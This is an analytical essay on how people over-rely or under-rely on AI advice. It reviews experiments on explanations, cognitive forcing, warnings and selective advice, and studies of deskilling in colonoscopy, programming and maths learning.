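When GPT-4o disagreed with the workers, they followed it 70% of the time. Kong and colleagues tested a rule that chose whichever answer was more likely to be right, given the worker's confidence and the model's record on the question. The rule followed GPT-4o in about 92% of disagreements and would have raised the workers' score by 2.6 points. With Llama, the same rule did 1.4 points worse than the workers. The researchers think this is because the workers could read the model's answer and judge its reasoning. Workers would have done better to defer more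 to GPT-4o, but their own judgement was worth keeping with Llama, the weaker model.

Whether too much reliance or too little does more harm can depend on how accurate the person is compared with the aid, even when the person's habits stay the same. The person in the hundred cases accepts 80% of good corrections and 70% of bad ones. The table shows the results of those habits with three different aids, assuming the person always gets 70 cases right alone.

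| Aid gets right | Only the aid right | Only the person right | Good corrections refused | Bad corrections accepted | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 | 20 | 2 | 14 | 64 |
| 80 | 20 | 10 | 4 | 7 | 79 |
| 95 | 27 | 2 | 5.4 | 1.4 | 90.2 |

The person would do better to ignore the weakest aid. With the strongest, they lose nearly five points by not following it every time, and most of their mistakes in choosing whether to follow it are refusals. In the chatbot experiments with planted errors, the AI was wrong at least half the time, so the experiments were likely to find large losses from accepting bad advice. In the reanalysis by Kong and colleagues, the AI was much better than the workers, so refusing good advice led to large losses. We can't infer much from either result about how people would behave with an AI of a different quality. The refusals also may not come from algorithm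 aversion, since people discount advice from other people too.

Real people do better than the first row of the table suggests. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected, people who were more accurate than the AI usually gained from it. They could not have gained if they had accepted bad corrections almost as readily as good ones. Over-reliance should therefore do the most harm where people know too little about the task and the AI is no better.

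Shared errors, where the person and the AI agree on a wrong answer, are a separate problem because the person would make them whether they accepted every correction or refused every one. There were ten in the hundred cases, more than the seven wrong corrections the person accepted. The danger is that people put too much confidence in agreement, and the remedy is evidence that neither they nor the AI has used yet.

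The amount of shared evidence also varies by subject, and Kong and colleagues estimate that the workers already had about 20% of the AI's evidence in maths, 4% in physics and almost none in moral reasoning. Because the overlap was so small, their data are a poor test of correlation neglect. The workers did not ignore the overlap completely, but the researchers could not tell how much of it the workers noticed. A radiologist and an AI looking at the same X-ray may share far more evidence.

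Accepting an AI's wrong answer is harder to excuse when people can see or easily find a sign of the error, no matter how accurate the AI is on average. A lawyer, for example, can find one by looking up a citation.

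## Do explanations, warnings and enforced thinking improve decisions?

Different accounts of over-reliance suggest different remedies, such as making people think before they accept advice, explaining the advice so that it is easier to check, or warning people about errors. Researchers have tested all of these, and several report that people accepted wrong advice less often. If people already neglect good advice, it also matters whether they accepted correct advice less often.

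### Three bad corrections avoided, four good ones lost

In the hundred invented cases, the person accepts 16 of the 20 good corrections and 7 of the 10 bad ones, and gets 79 cases right. Suppose a designer adds friction, such as a wait or a compulsory question, and the person now accepts 12 good corrections and 4 bad ones. Over-reliance falls from 70% to 40%, but under-reliance rises from 20% to 40%, and the person gets 78 cases right.

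The score falls even though the person has become better at telling good corrections from bad ones. Before the change, their judgement added 1.3 right answers to what they would have got by following the aid equally often at random. They now follow it in 16 of the 30 disagreements. Doing so at random would give 75.3 right answers, and their judgement adds 2.7. That is about twice as much as before, but the gain is smaller than what they lose by following a fairly good aid less often.

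A remedy raises the score only if it prevents more bad acceptances than good ones. General suspicion would not help here, because rejecting some of the 23 accepted corrections at random would lose more than two good ones for every bad one avoided. The person needs a way to tell right advice from wrong, such as a source to check the answer against.

The result also depends on the aid. The table applies the same friction to the three aids from the last section, assuming that for each aid it lowers acceptance of good corrections from 80% to 60% and of bad ones from 70% to 40%.

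| Aid gets right | Score without friction | Score with friction |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 64 | 68 |
| 80 | 79 | 78 |
| 95 | 90.2 | 85.4 |

Friction will therefore tend to look beneficial in experiments where the aid is often wrong. Its value also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. With the middle aid, friction becomes worthwhile if an error the aid introduces does at least a third more harm than one it removes, not counting the time friction takes.

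### Explanations that people can check

Designers of "explainable AI" hoped that people who could see the reasons for a recommendation would notice when the reasons were bad. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested this on three datasets, including the law school questions that Guo and colleagues later reanalysed. People and the AI did better together than either did alone, but explanations did not increase the gain. They made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

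Earlier studies had found that explanations improved results, but only where the AI alone did better than both the person and the team. In that situation, people can improve their results by accepting more of the AI's corrections, even if they are no better at judging them. If an explanation raised acceptance of all corrections by 10 percentage points in the hundred cases, the person would accept two more good ones and one more bad one, and the score would rise to 80. In Bansal's tests, the aid was only as accurate as the person, so there were as many bad corrections as good ones, and the gains and losses would cancel out. Explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together in the much larger set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected.

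One reason may be that people don't examine the explanations, because reading each one closely takes effort. They may instead treat the presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos and Jörke, 2022) argues that people can also be more selective, weighing the effort and benefits of engaging with the task against those of just relying on the AI. On this account, an explanation that is as hard to follow as the original problem gives them no reason to engage.

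To test this, they had participants work with a simulated AI to find the exit of a maze, and varied the effort required and the benefits. Explanations reduced over-reliance in some conditions. This fits the earlier checking rule, since a check becomes worthwhile when it takes less effort. Mazes suit this test because checking whether a proposed route hits a wall is much quicker than finding a route.

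Vasconcelos and Jörke also tried to measure the effort involved. They adapted a method that estimates how burdensome people find a task from how much pay they will give up to avoid it, and used it to value different explanations. This partly answers the objection that defenders of the sensible-economy view can assume thinking takes however much effort suits their argument.

Most explanations are harder to check than a route through a maze. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) had 200 people judge whether each of twelve cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Participants could change their answers after seeing an AI's verdict, which the researchers had set to be right half the time. About half also saw how much each of several features of the car had contributed to the verdict. On average, participants switched from a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times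 and from right to wrong 1.0 times, so the advice made their answers less accurate overall.

Matschak and colleagues conclude that transparency has two opposing effects. People who found the AI transparent also tended to think it competent and to hold it responsible for the outcome, and both attitudes were associated with more harmful switches. When the researchers controlled for these attitudes, people who found the AI transparent made fewer harmful switches. But overall, perceived transparency had almost exactly the same positive association with helpful switches as with harmful ones, similar to what Bansal and colleagues found.

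The evidence that explanations caused any of this is weak. The researchers randomly assigned who saw explanations, but they could not assign how transparent the AI seemed to participants. Participants rated the AI after the task, so relying on it may have led them to rate it more highly. The explanations themselves made little difference. The reported correlations imply that people who saw them made about 0.3 more harmful switches and 0.1 more helpful ones over the twelve cars, and both differences could easily be due to chance.

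These explanations probably failed to help people spot errors because they didn't make the estimates much easier to check. Someone who learns that a car's features raised the estimate still has to judge whether they raised it too much, and that takes the same knowledge of car prices as the original question.

### Thirty seconds before the answer

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried to make people use explanations instead of trying to improve the explanations. They took cognitive forcing from medicine, where doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt a hasty diagnosis.

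In their online experiment, 199 people looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. One group worked without help. The others had a simulated AI that listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested replacements, estimating how much each would reduce the carbohydrates and how similar it would taste.

Two of the groups with AI saw all this at once, and one of these also saw a note of the AI's confidence when the AI was unsure. The other three used cognitive forcing. One had to click a button to see the suggestion, another had to answer before seeing it and could then change the answer, and the last had to wait 30 seconds and meanwhile saw a message that the AI was processing the image.

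Cognitive forcing significantly reduced over-reliance compared with showing the AI's suggestion immediately, but people still followed some wrong suggestions when they would have chosen better alone. The task suited cognitive forcing because anyone who spent the extra time comparing the list of ingredients with the picture of the plate could see whether the AI had recognised the food correctly.

Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, finding them more difficult and liking and trusting them less. Buçinca and colleagues had expected this, because the designs demand more effort. But the lower trust suggests another reason why over-reliance fell. A tiresome interface may lower people's opinion of the AI, so that they follow it less without examining its suggestions more closely. They would then also reject more of its correct suggestions.

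On average, people who enjoy thinking benefited more from cognitive forcing. This is a problem for proposals to use it to help cognitive misers, because the people who most need the help benefited less. A 30-second wait gives everyone time to think, but someone who dislikes thinking can wait without considering the problem. People who enjoy thinking were already less likely to follow a chatbot's wrong answers in Shaw and Nave's studies, so cognitive forcing may widen the gap between the two groups.

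Waiting also takes time in cases where it was not needed. A 30-second wait in each of the hundred cases would add 50 minutes, and in 60 of those cases both the person and the aid were right from the start.

### Advice on request, or only after a disagreement

Designers could reduce this burden by showing advice only when the person wants it or when it might change the answer. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) tested both options. Participants decided whether two photographs showed the same man, with help from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. The researchers told them the AI could be wrong, but not how often, and offered a bonus to the top 10%.

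In one experiment, 80 people saw the AI's verdict at once for half the pairs and had to press a key to see it for the other half. They pressed the key for only 27% of those pairs. Their overall accuracy was about the same either way. When they had to ask, they did slightly worse on pairs the AI got right, because they often went without help they needed, and somewhat better on pairs it got wrong, though the second difference could have been chance. This is much like the trade-off in the hundred cases, since people who see less advice have fewer chances to be misled or corrected.

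People also followed the verdict more readily when they had asked for it. They probably asked when they were unsure, and so had little basis for rejecting it.

In another experiment, 77 people always saw the verdict but could ask for a score showing how similar the AI had found the two faces. They asked on 13% of pairs, and on those pairs they followed the verdict less often than when they saw the score automatically. Kokje and colleagues conclude that providing the score on request reduced over-reliance. But they also suggest that people asked for it when they already doubted the verdict, which could by itself explain why they followed it less. Across all pairs, making people ask for the score had no significant effect on accuracy, whether the AI was right or wrong.

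The remaining experiment, with 86 people, is the most informative. On some pairs, participants answered first, saw the AI's verdict only if it disagreed with them, and could then change their answer. The table shows the results converted to errors per 1,000 pairs.

| Type of error | Verdict shown at once | Verdict shown only after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected a right verdict | 56 | 40 |
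| Agreed with a wrong verdict after seeing it | 21 | 9 |
| Made the AI's mistake without seeing its verdict | – | 19 |
| Total | 77 | 68 |

The difference in the totals could be due to chance. Kokje and colleagues say that delaying advice or showing it selectively can reduce over-reliance but also lead people to reject more correct advice. In this experiment, almost the opposite happened when people answered first. They rejected fewer correct verdicts, and they ended up making the same mistake as the AI on 28 pairs per 1,000 instead of 21.

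The researchers' summary rests partly on the finding that people agreed with the AI's verdicts less often when they saw only the ones that contradicted their own. But showing only those verdicts is bound to make agreement look lower, because when people see every verdict, most match what they would have said anyway.

For the same reason, the AI probably misled people who saw its verdict at once less often than the 21 errors in the middle column suggest. When people answered first, they made the same mistake as the AI on 19 of every 1,000 pairs before seeing any verdict, so people would probably have made most of the 21 errors alone.

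Selective advice still helped people overall. Their first answers were right about 88% of the time and their final answers 93% of the time, slightly above the AI's own 92.5%. But this design can't catch an error that the person and the AI share. Participants knew they would see a verdict only after a disagreement, so when none appeared, they knew the AI agreed and moved on to the next pair.

### Questioning a plan before accepting it

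People now often ask AI for work that takes longer to review than a yes-or-no verdict. A chatbot asked to write a report may first list its planned steps, which a person can check for mistakes before accepting the draft. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether making people question the plan would help.

In one study, 214 people reviewed plans and drafts that GPT-4o had produced in advance for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews and summarising a news article. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error, which the corresponding draft repeated. One plan had a wrong step, one left out a necessary step, and one included irrelevant steps.

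After giving a first opinion of the plan and draft, some participants had to identify an assumption behind at least one step of the plan. Others had to pick the most important step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both exercises, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed". Everyone then wrote feedback on the AI's work, with a possible bonus for good feedback, and the researchers checked whether the feedback mentioned the planted error.

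People who looked for assumptions missed significantly fewer errors than those who answered the what-if question. Ghosh and colleagues therefore recommend the assumptions exercise as the most effective at reducing over-reliance. But none of the exercises differed significantly from clicking "Proceed", either in how many errors people missed or how often they rejected sound work. The difference between the two exercises could mean that looking for assumptions helps, that the what-if question distracts people, or both.

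The researchers' follow-up analysis, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, seems to contradict their recommendation. In it, people who looked for assumptions had less than half the odds of accurate feedback of those who clicked "Proceed", although their unadjusted accuracy was the highest of any group. Tasks with planted errors also appear easier than the others, although people did worse on them. Since both results are the reverse of the unadjusted ones, the analysis may have counted inaccurate feedback as accurate. If so, it would support the assumptions exercise, but it is hard to rely on until someone resolves the contradiction.

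Participants rated the two exercises together as more helpful than either one alone, although doing both did not significantly reduce over-reliance. Buçinca's participants had disliked the designs that worked best. Asking people which remedy they preferred would not have identified the best one in either experiment.

Ghosh and colleagues also watched 12 other people think aloud while doing some of the tasks. While answering the questions, they often went back to the source material, even if they had hardly looked at it before. Prompting people to return to the sources may be the most useful thing such an exercise can do, because someone who thinks harder about a plausible plan may still find nothing wrong with it, but the original reviews or meeting minutes can show what it left out.

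### Telling people that the AI makes mistakes

A warning takes only a few seconds to read and doesn't slow down every later decision. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, tested warnings in three experiments about an invented disease. Participants decided whether each patient had the disease by judging whether dark or light cells were in the majority in a picture of tissue. An AI labelled 60 samples and got ten wrong. All ten had the same 60–40 mix of colours, and participants could see the right answer in the picture.

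| Experiment | What the warning said | Wrong labels accepted with warning | Wrong labels accepted without warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% of recommendations are wrong | 13% | 29% |
| 1 | 80% of recommendations are correct | 20% | 29% |
| 2 | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 17% | 30% |
| 3 | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 32% | 35% |

In the first experiment, 175 students received one of the two figures or no information about accuracy. The figures mean the same thing, but only the one about errors produced a statistically clear improvement over no information, and only in the second half of the samples. Students told that 80% of the recommendations were correct did not differ reliably from either of the other groups, so the evidence that wording matters is weak. Vicente and Matute cite earlier work by Kim and Song in which people accepted fewer recommendations after receiving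 either kind of figure, with no difference between the two.

A warning may work mainly by reminding people to look at the sample. This one doesn't seem to have worked by correcting students' beliefs about the average error rate. Students who received no figure later estimated that 22% of the labels were wrong, close to the true 17%, yet they accepted the most wrong labels. Those told "80% correct" gave the highest estimate, 35%, but accepted more wrong labels than those told "20% wrong", who estimated 27%. The students gave these estimates after the task, so the estimates may reflect errors they noticed during it. Still, the pattern resembles Skitka's flight simulation, where students underrated their aid and followed its wrong instructions anyway.

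The later experiments used a general warning, and the results are less encouraging. The warning nearly halved the acceptance of wrong labels in the second experiment (198 people) but had no significant effect in the third (243 people), although the task and warning were the same. Across the two experiments, people accepted about 24% of wrong labels with the warning and 32% without it. In the third experiment, people who worked without any AI got 4% of the same samples wrong, so even on the combined figures the warning prevented less than a third of the errors that the wrong labels added.

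Vicente and Matute argue that the warning also protected people in the third experiment after the AI was switched off. On samples like those the AI had mislabelled, people who had been warned then made errors 15% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had not been warned and 6% for those who had never had AI help. Only the unwarned group did significantly worse than the group that had never had AI help. But testing whether the warning worked requires comparing the warned and unwarned groups, and they did not differ significantly.

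These experiments could hardly detect whether warnings lead people to reject good advice. Most of the samples were so easy that people got nearly all of them right with or without help, so the AI's correct labels could prevent few errors. Over all 60 samples in the third experiment, people made errors about 3% of the time without AI and about 6% with it. Even a warning that made people distrust all the AI's labels would therefore probably have reduced their errors.

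Kokje and colleagues describe an earlier face-matching experiment in which they told participants different things about an AI's accuracy while keeping its real accuracy the same. Participants followed the AI more often when they believed it was very accurate. Information about average accuracy can therefore change how often people follow advice without helping them choose which advice to follow.

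A warning that appears beside every answer, like the ineffective "Verify" label in Skitka's simulation, has the same problem because it doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A warning that appeared only beside doubtful answers would be more informative, but the designer would need a way to identify those answers in advance. If the warning depended on the AI's confidence, its most confident mistakes would carry no warning.

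## Does relying on AI weaken unaided skill?

Checking a machine's answer takes skill, and people may lose that skill, or never acquire it, if the machine does most of their work. Someone could make a sensible decision about every answer and still end up unable to catch errors.

The earlier example illustrates how this could happen. A 3-minute check caught six in ten errors, each of which would waste an hour. With 10% of 1,000 answers wrong, it was worth checking them all, though 40 of the 100 errors still got through. But the assistant now does the work that used to keep the user in practice, so suppose that after a while the same check catches only four errors in ten. Checking is then worthwhile only if more than 12.5% of answers are wrong. With the error rate still at 10%, a user who weighs effort against benefit correctly will stop checking, and all 100 errors will get through.

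It is hard to say whether relying on AI weakens people's unaided skill, partly because writers on the subject often conflate three effects. A student who uses AI may never learn a skill, a doctor who already has the skill may lose it, and people who still have the skill may give up sooner when they work alone. Medical Brief's *AI threat of 'de-skilling' for medical trainees* reports that a review in the *New England Journal of Medicine* calls failing to learn "never-skilling" and losing a skill "de-skilling". *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine* (Natali, Marconi and colleagues, 2025) calls the lost chance to learn "upskilling inhibition". The difference matters because someone who has stopped concentrating may recover within a day, while someone who never learned the skill has to be taught.

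### Better practice, worse test scores

The best-known evidence on learning comes from a randomised mathematics experiment at a large high school in Turkey, described in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in a journal in 2025). PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms had four 90-minute sessions in the autumn of 2023. Some students practised alone, some used a plain version of ChatGPT, and others used a version that gave hints but not the answer.

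KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students who practised with a plain chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than students who practised alone, but scored 17% lower on a later test without it. Students who used a tutor version of the chatbot solved 127% more practice problems than those who practised alone and did about as well on the test.

The hints seem to have prevented the harm, but they did not help students learn more, even though practice scores more than doubled. A teacher who saw only the practice work would have thought both chatbots were a great success. Students who used AI also overestimated how much they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton. This is the same kind of mistake people made when they expected a chatbot to save them a minute, and it makes the problem harder to correct because students who think they are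 learning have no reason to change how they study.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used before. Everyone had instructions and could search the web, and half also had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz on Trio without AI.

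The programmers who had the assistant scored an average of 4.15 points out of 27 lower than those without it, a gap of about 15 percentage points, though the paper gives 17. They were not significantly faster, partly because some spent a long time writing questions to the assistant. The difference in scores was largest on questions about finding faults in code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the programmers without AI made more errors during the tasks, typically three compared with one, and had to fix them themselves.

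The researchers then watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the people with AI by how they had used it.

| How they used the assistant | People | Quiz score | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 |
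| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged 69%, and the other 12 people with AI averaged 33%. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* gives an average of 67% for the group without AI. On these figures, half of the people with AI learned about as much as they would have without it, and the other half learned far less.

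But the programmers chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more able to begin with. The groups are also tiny. The table is more useful as a source of ideas than as proof that asking for explanations protects learning. People who typed out the assistant's code by hand took longer than those who pasted it but did no better on the quiz, which suggests that effort has to go into understanding to help learning.

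The programmers also had little reason to learn. Shen and Tamkin paid them a flat $150 and told them to finish as fast as they could, and someone who expects never to use Trio again loses nothing by letting the assistant write the code. Even so, several said they had been lazy or wished they had paid more attention. In a real job, they might take more care because they would need the library again, or they might be under even more pressure to finish.

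### Colonoscopies without the AI

Evidence that experts lose existing skills comes mainly from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for growths called adenomas, which can become cancerous. AI systems can now mark suspicious areas on the screen.

In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help detect adenomas. The doctors had the AI for only some examinations, and the researchers looked only at those without it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months after. Given the statistical uncertainty, the fall of 6 percentage points could be as small as 1.6 or as large as 10.5.

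The study was not randomized, so the AI may not have caused the fall. The review lists changes over time, seasonal variation and differences between patients as possible explanations. Differences between patients are a particular concern because all examinations were unaided before the AI was introduced, but only some were afterwards. If there was a reason for not using the AI in those later examinations, the patients may have been less likely to have an adenoma. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for some differences, but they could adjust only for what they had recorded.

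Even if the AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have become less attentive rather than less skilled. Each had performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies, according to Scientific American, so they seem unlikely to have forgotten what an adenoma looks like within three months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the AI become less motivated and less focused without it, which resembles the fading attention that human-factors researchers describe.

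*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that tested how doctors perform after AI is taken away. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Yuichi Mori had also worked on the Polish study. The table gives the share of examinations in which doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

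| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, performance did not change significantly in either group from the first period to the last, so the doctors had neither lost skill nor learned anything lasting from the AI.

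Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations when the researchers measured their unaided work. They suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using AI. That would help a hospital that gives up its AI, but most hospitals will keep theirs. If the system fails for a morning, their doctors will be like the Polish doctors, working unaided for a short time while otherwise using AI regularly.

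The Norwegian result is also less reassuring than it looks. For the experienced doctors, the data are consistent with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. These doctors found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. The less experienced doctors were still learning, and ordinary improvement over the average of 17 months between the first and last periods could have hidden a loss of skill. Some of them also did very few examinations in the last period.

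Pedersen and colleagues mention another study, by Okumura and others, in which unaided detection held steady for three years after AI arrived, though there too it is hard to separate the effect of AI from that of growing experience. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors trained with AI did better in their later examinations, but they studied only six doctors. These studies do not establish that AI makes doctors worse at colonoscopy, but the Polish study is a good reason to keep measuring their unaided performance.

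A clearer case of forgetting comes from outside medicine. Scientific American describes a 2018 study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila and others of accountants who had used a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. When they lost the system, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Ten years without practice may be a better guide to what prolonged reliance could do than three months of working with AI on some days.

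### Giving up on fractions

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested whether people try less hard after using AI. They ran three online experiments, each lasting about 15 minutes or less.

In the first experiment, people worked through 12 fraction problems. Some had a sidebar with GPT-5, which already had the solution to each problem, and they could get it by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers. The second experiment was similar, and the third used reading comprehension questions.

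| Experiment | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2. Fractions | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3. Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the effect. To exclude people who could not do fractions, Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but someone with the AI could pass that test without being able to do fractions. They excluded 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 people with it, mostly for low practice scores, so more of the weaker participants remained in the AI group. They noticed the problem and fixed it in the second experiment by testing everyone beforehand. The gap in problems solved then shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant.

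In all three experiments, about half of the gap in problems solved came from extra skipping and the rest from extra wrong answers. Some of the skipping may also have resulted from not having learned, since people who had solved the practice problems themselves were better prepared for the last three, and a problem you can't do is more tempting to skip. Liu and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that skipping measures persistence independently of ability because a wrong answer carried no penalty.

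Skipping problems may also have been sensible, since it saved effort and participants earned the same either way. But people who had never had the AI were paid the same way and skipped less. Liu and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that quick answers change people's idea of how long a problem should take, which makes working alone feel like more of a burden. In terms of the checking rule, checking feels like more effort even though it takes no longer than before.

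The way people used the AI mattered here too. In the second experiment, 61% of the people given the AI said they had mainly asked it for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76% and skipped 5%, much like people who had never had the AI. The groups had done about equally well on the test beforehand, which makes it less likely that the hint-seekers were simply better at fractions, though they could still have been more interested in learning.

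Online experiments like these also depend on the control group not using AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did in the next pilot, after stricter instructions. Shen and Tamkin had to move to a platform that let them record screens. Liu and colleagues asked their participants not to use AI, and any who ignored the request would have made the comparison less reliable.

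Nobody knows how long the effect lasts. The researchers tested people immediately after removing the AI, and a reluctance to work alone that fades within hours would matter much less than one that builds up over years of use. Amar Ujala's *एआई से आसान हुआ काम* (2026), which summarises a feature in *Nature*, mentions a survey in which about 20% of university students who use AI said they now found it harder to work on problems without it. That suggests a more lasting effect, but students may not be good judges of how well they would have managed if they had never used AI.

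A 2025 study from MIT attracted more attention than any of these experiments, although it is weaker evidence. Nataliya Kosmyna and others recorded the brain activity of 54 people writing essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or alone, and found the weakest connections between brain regions in the ChatGPT group. Only 18 people returned for the session in which the researchers swapped who had ChatGPT, and Liu and colleagues count the study among those limited by small samples. More fundamentally, a brain would be expected to do less while ChatGPT is writing the essay, so only a later test without the tool can show that someone has become less able.

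### Skills worth losing

Keeping up a skill may be a waste of time if a machine does the task well and is always available. Many people can no longer do long division in their heads, and few of them miss being able to. Satellite navigation has weakened people's ability to find their way, as Rinta-Kahila told Scientific American, but most drivers would not give it up.

In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, Tanner (2026) reports that Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and health executive, used to worry that younger colleagues trained on keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says they don't need to, because the newer methods can deal with many of those complications. Until the technology improved, however, a patient with a complication still needed a surgeon who could perform open surgery.

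Some people would argue that a doctor's ability to diagnose unaided is less valuable if AI is much better at diagnosis. Medical Economics describes a comparison in which OpenAI's o3 model put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 doctors did so in 15.9% of the 302 cases they reviewed. Vaccaro and colleagues' results partly support this argument, since people who worked with an AI more accurate than they were usually did worse than the AI alone.

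In the example at the start of this section, where 10% of answers are wrong, a user who catches six errors in ten loses 5,400 minutes per 1,000 answers to checking and missed errors. A user whose skill has become too poor to make checking worthwhile doesn't check, and loses 6,000. Keeping the skill therefore saves 600 minutes per 1,000 answers, and it makes sense to spend up to that much time maintaining it. If only 5% of answers are wrong, neither user should check, so the skill saves no time. But if each of those errors wastes ten hours instead of one, both should check, and the better skill saves 100 hours per 1,000 answers.

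By this reasoning, mental arithmetic is easy to give up because calculators almost never make mistakes, though people still need a rough sense of how big the answer should be in case they press the wrong key. Fractions are harder to give up because, as Liu and colleagues argue, students need to understand them before they can learn algebra. A student who leaves fractions to a machine may therefore have trouble learning algebra too.

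Shen and Tamkin make a similar distinction for programmers. They expect remembering exact syntax to matter less as AI writes more code, but people who supervise the AI must still be able to read code, find faults in it and understand its concepts well enough to recognize a wrong design. Anthropic, which employs Tamkin and sells a coding assistant, also says that people will need the skills to catch errors and oversee AI. The programmers with AI fell furthest behind those without it in finding faults, one of the skills that supervisors would need.

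Other checks require little of the skill that the machine replaces. A lawyer who has forgotten how to write a good brief can still look up whether a case exists. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people could spot a mistyped digit by looking carefully at the table, but they had to know a rule about emissions to spot that it had been misapplied. People can safely lose more skill when they can check the answer against a source.

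On a mammogram there is often no such source, so the radiologist has to read the image again. VietNamNet's *AI có làm 'thoái hóa kỹ năng' bác sĩ?* gives figures for the earlier point that wrong AI suggestions mislead less experienced radiologists more. When the AI was wrong, the least experienced radiologists read 20% of mammograms correctly, those with moderate experience 25%, and even the most experienced only 46%. The most experienced had presumably gained most of their experience by reading scans without AI, which the next generation may have much less opportunity to do.

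## How to design assistants that support human judgement

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) proposed that computers should help people think instead of thinking for them. He had kept a record of his working time and concluded that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He once spent several hours converting data from different experiments into a comparable form, then needed only a few seconds to see what he wanted to know. He wanted computers to take over this preparation, while people set the goals, came up with hypotheses and judged the results.

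In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, the engineer Douglas Engelbart (1962) aimed to increase people's ability to approach, understand and solve complex problems. He treated a person's language, methods and training as part of the system, along with the machine. To show how much a tool affects intellectual work, he tied a pencil to a brick and measured how badly people wrote with it.

Chatbots don't fit Licklider's division of labour, because they also suggest hypotheses and judge results. Designers therefore have to decide how much of the judging to leave to the person.

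### Criticising, asking and giving evidence

Most assistants answer the question and leave the user to accept or reject the answer. An assistant could instead wait for the user's answer and then criticise it. The face-matching design that showed the AI's answer only when it differed from the user's came close to this, but it couldn't catch mistakes that the user and the AI shared.

Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Agency Surrender*, propose a stronger version in which several AI agents, one of them a devil's advocate, present conflicting arguments and the user has to settle the dispute. They have not tested this. An agent told to object to everything will object as often to right answers as to wrong ones, so the user cannot tell from an objection whether the answer is wrong. The user has to judge the argument, which may take as much knowledge as answering the original question.

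An assistant can also ask questions that lead people to find a flaw themselves. In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023), 204 people judged whether statements on divisive social issues were logically valid. Some got no help, some saw an AI's explanations, and others saw similar information phrased as questions. People recognised flawed statements better with the questions than with explanations or no help. MIT Media Lab, where the researchers worked, also reports that the questions made people keener to check other sources.

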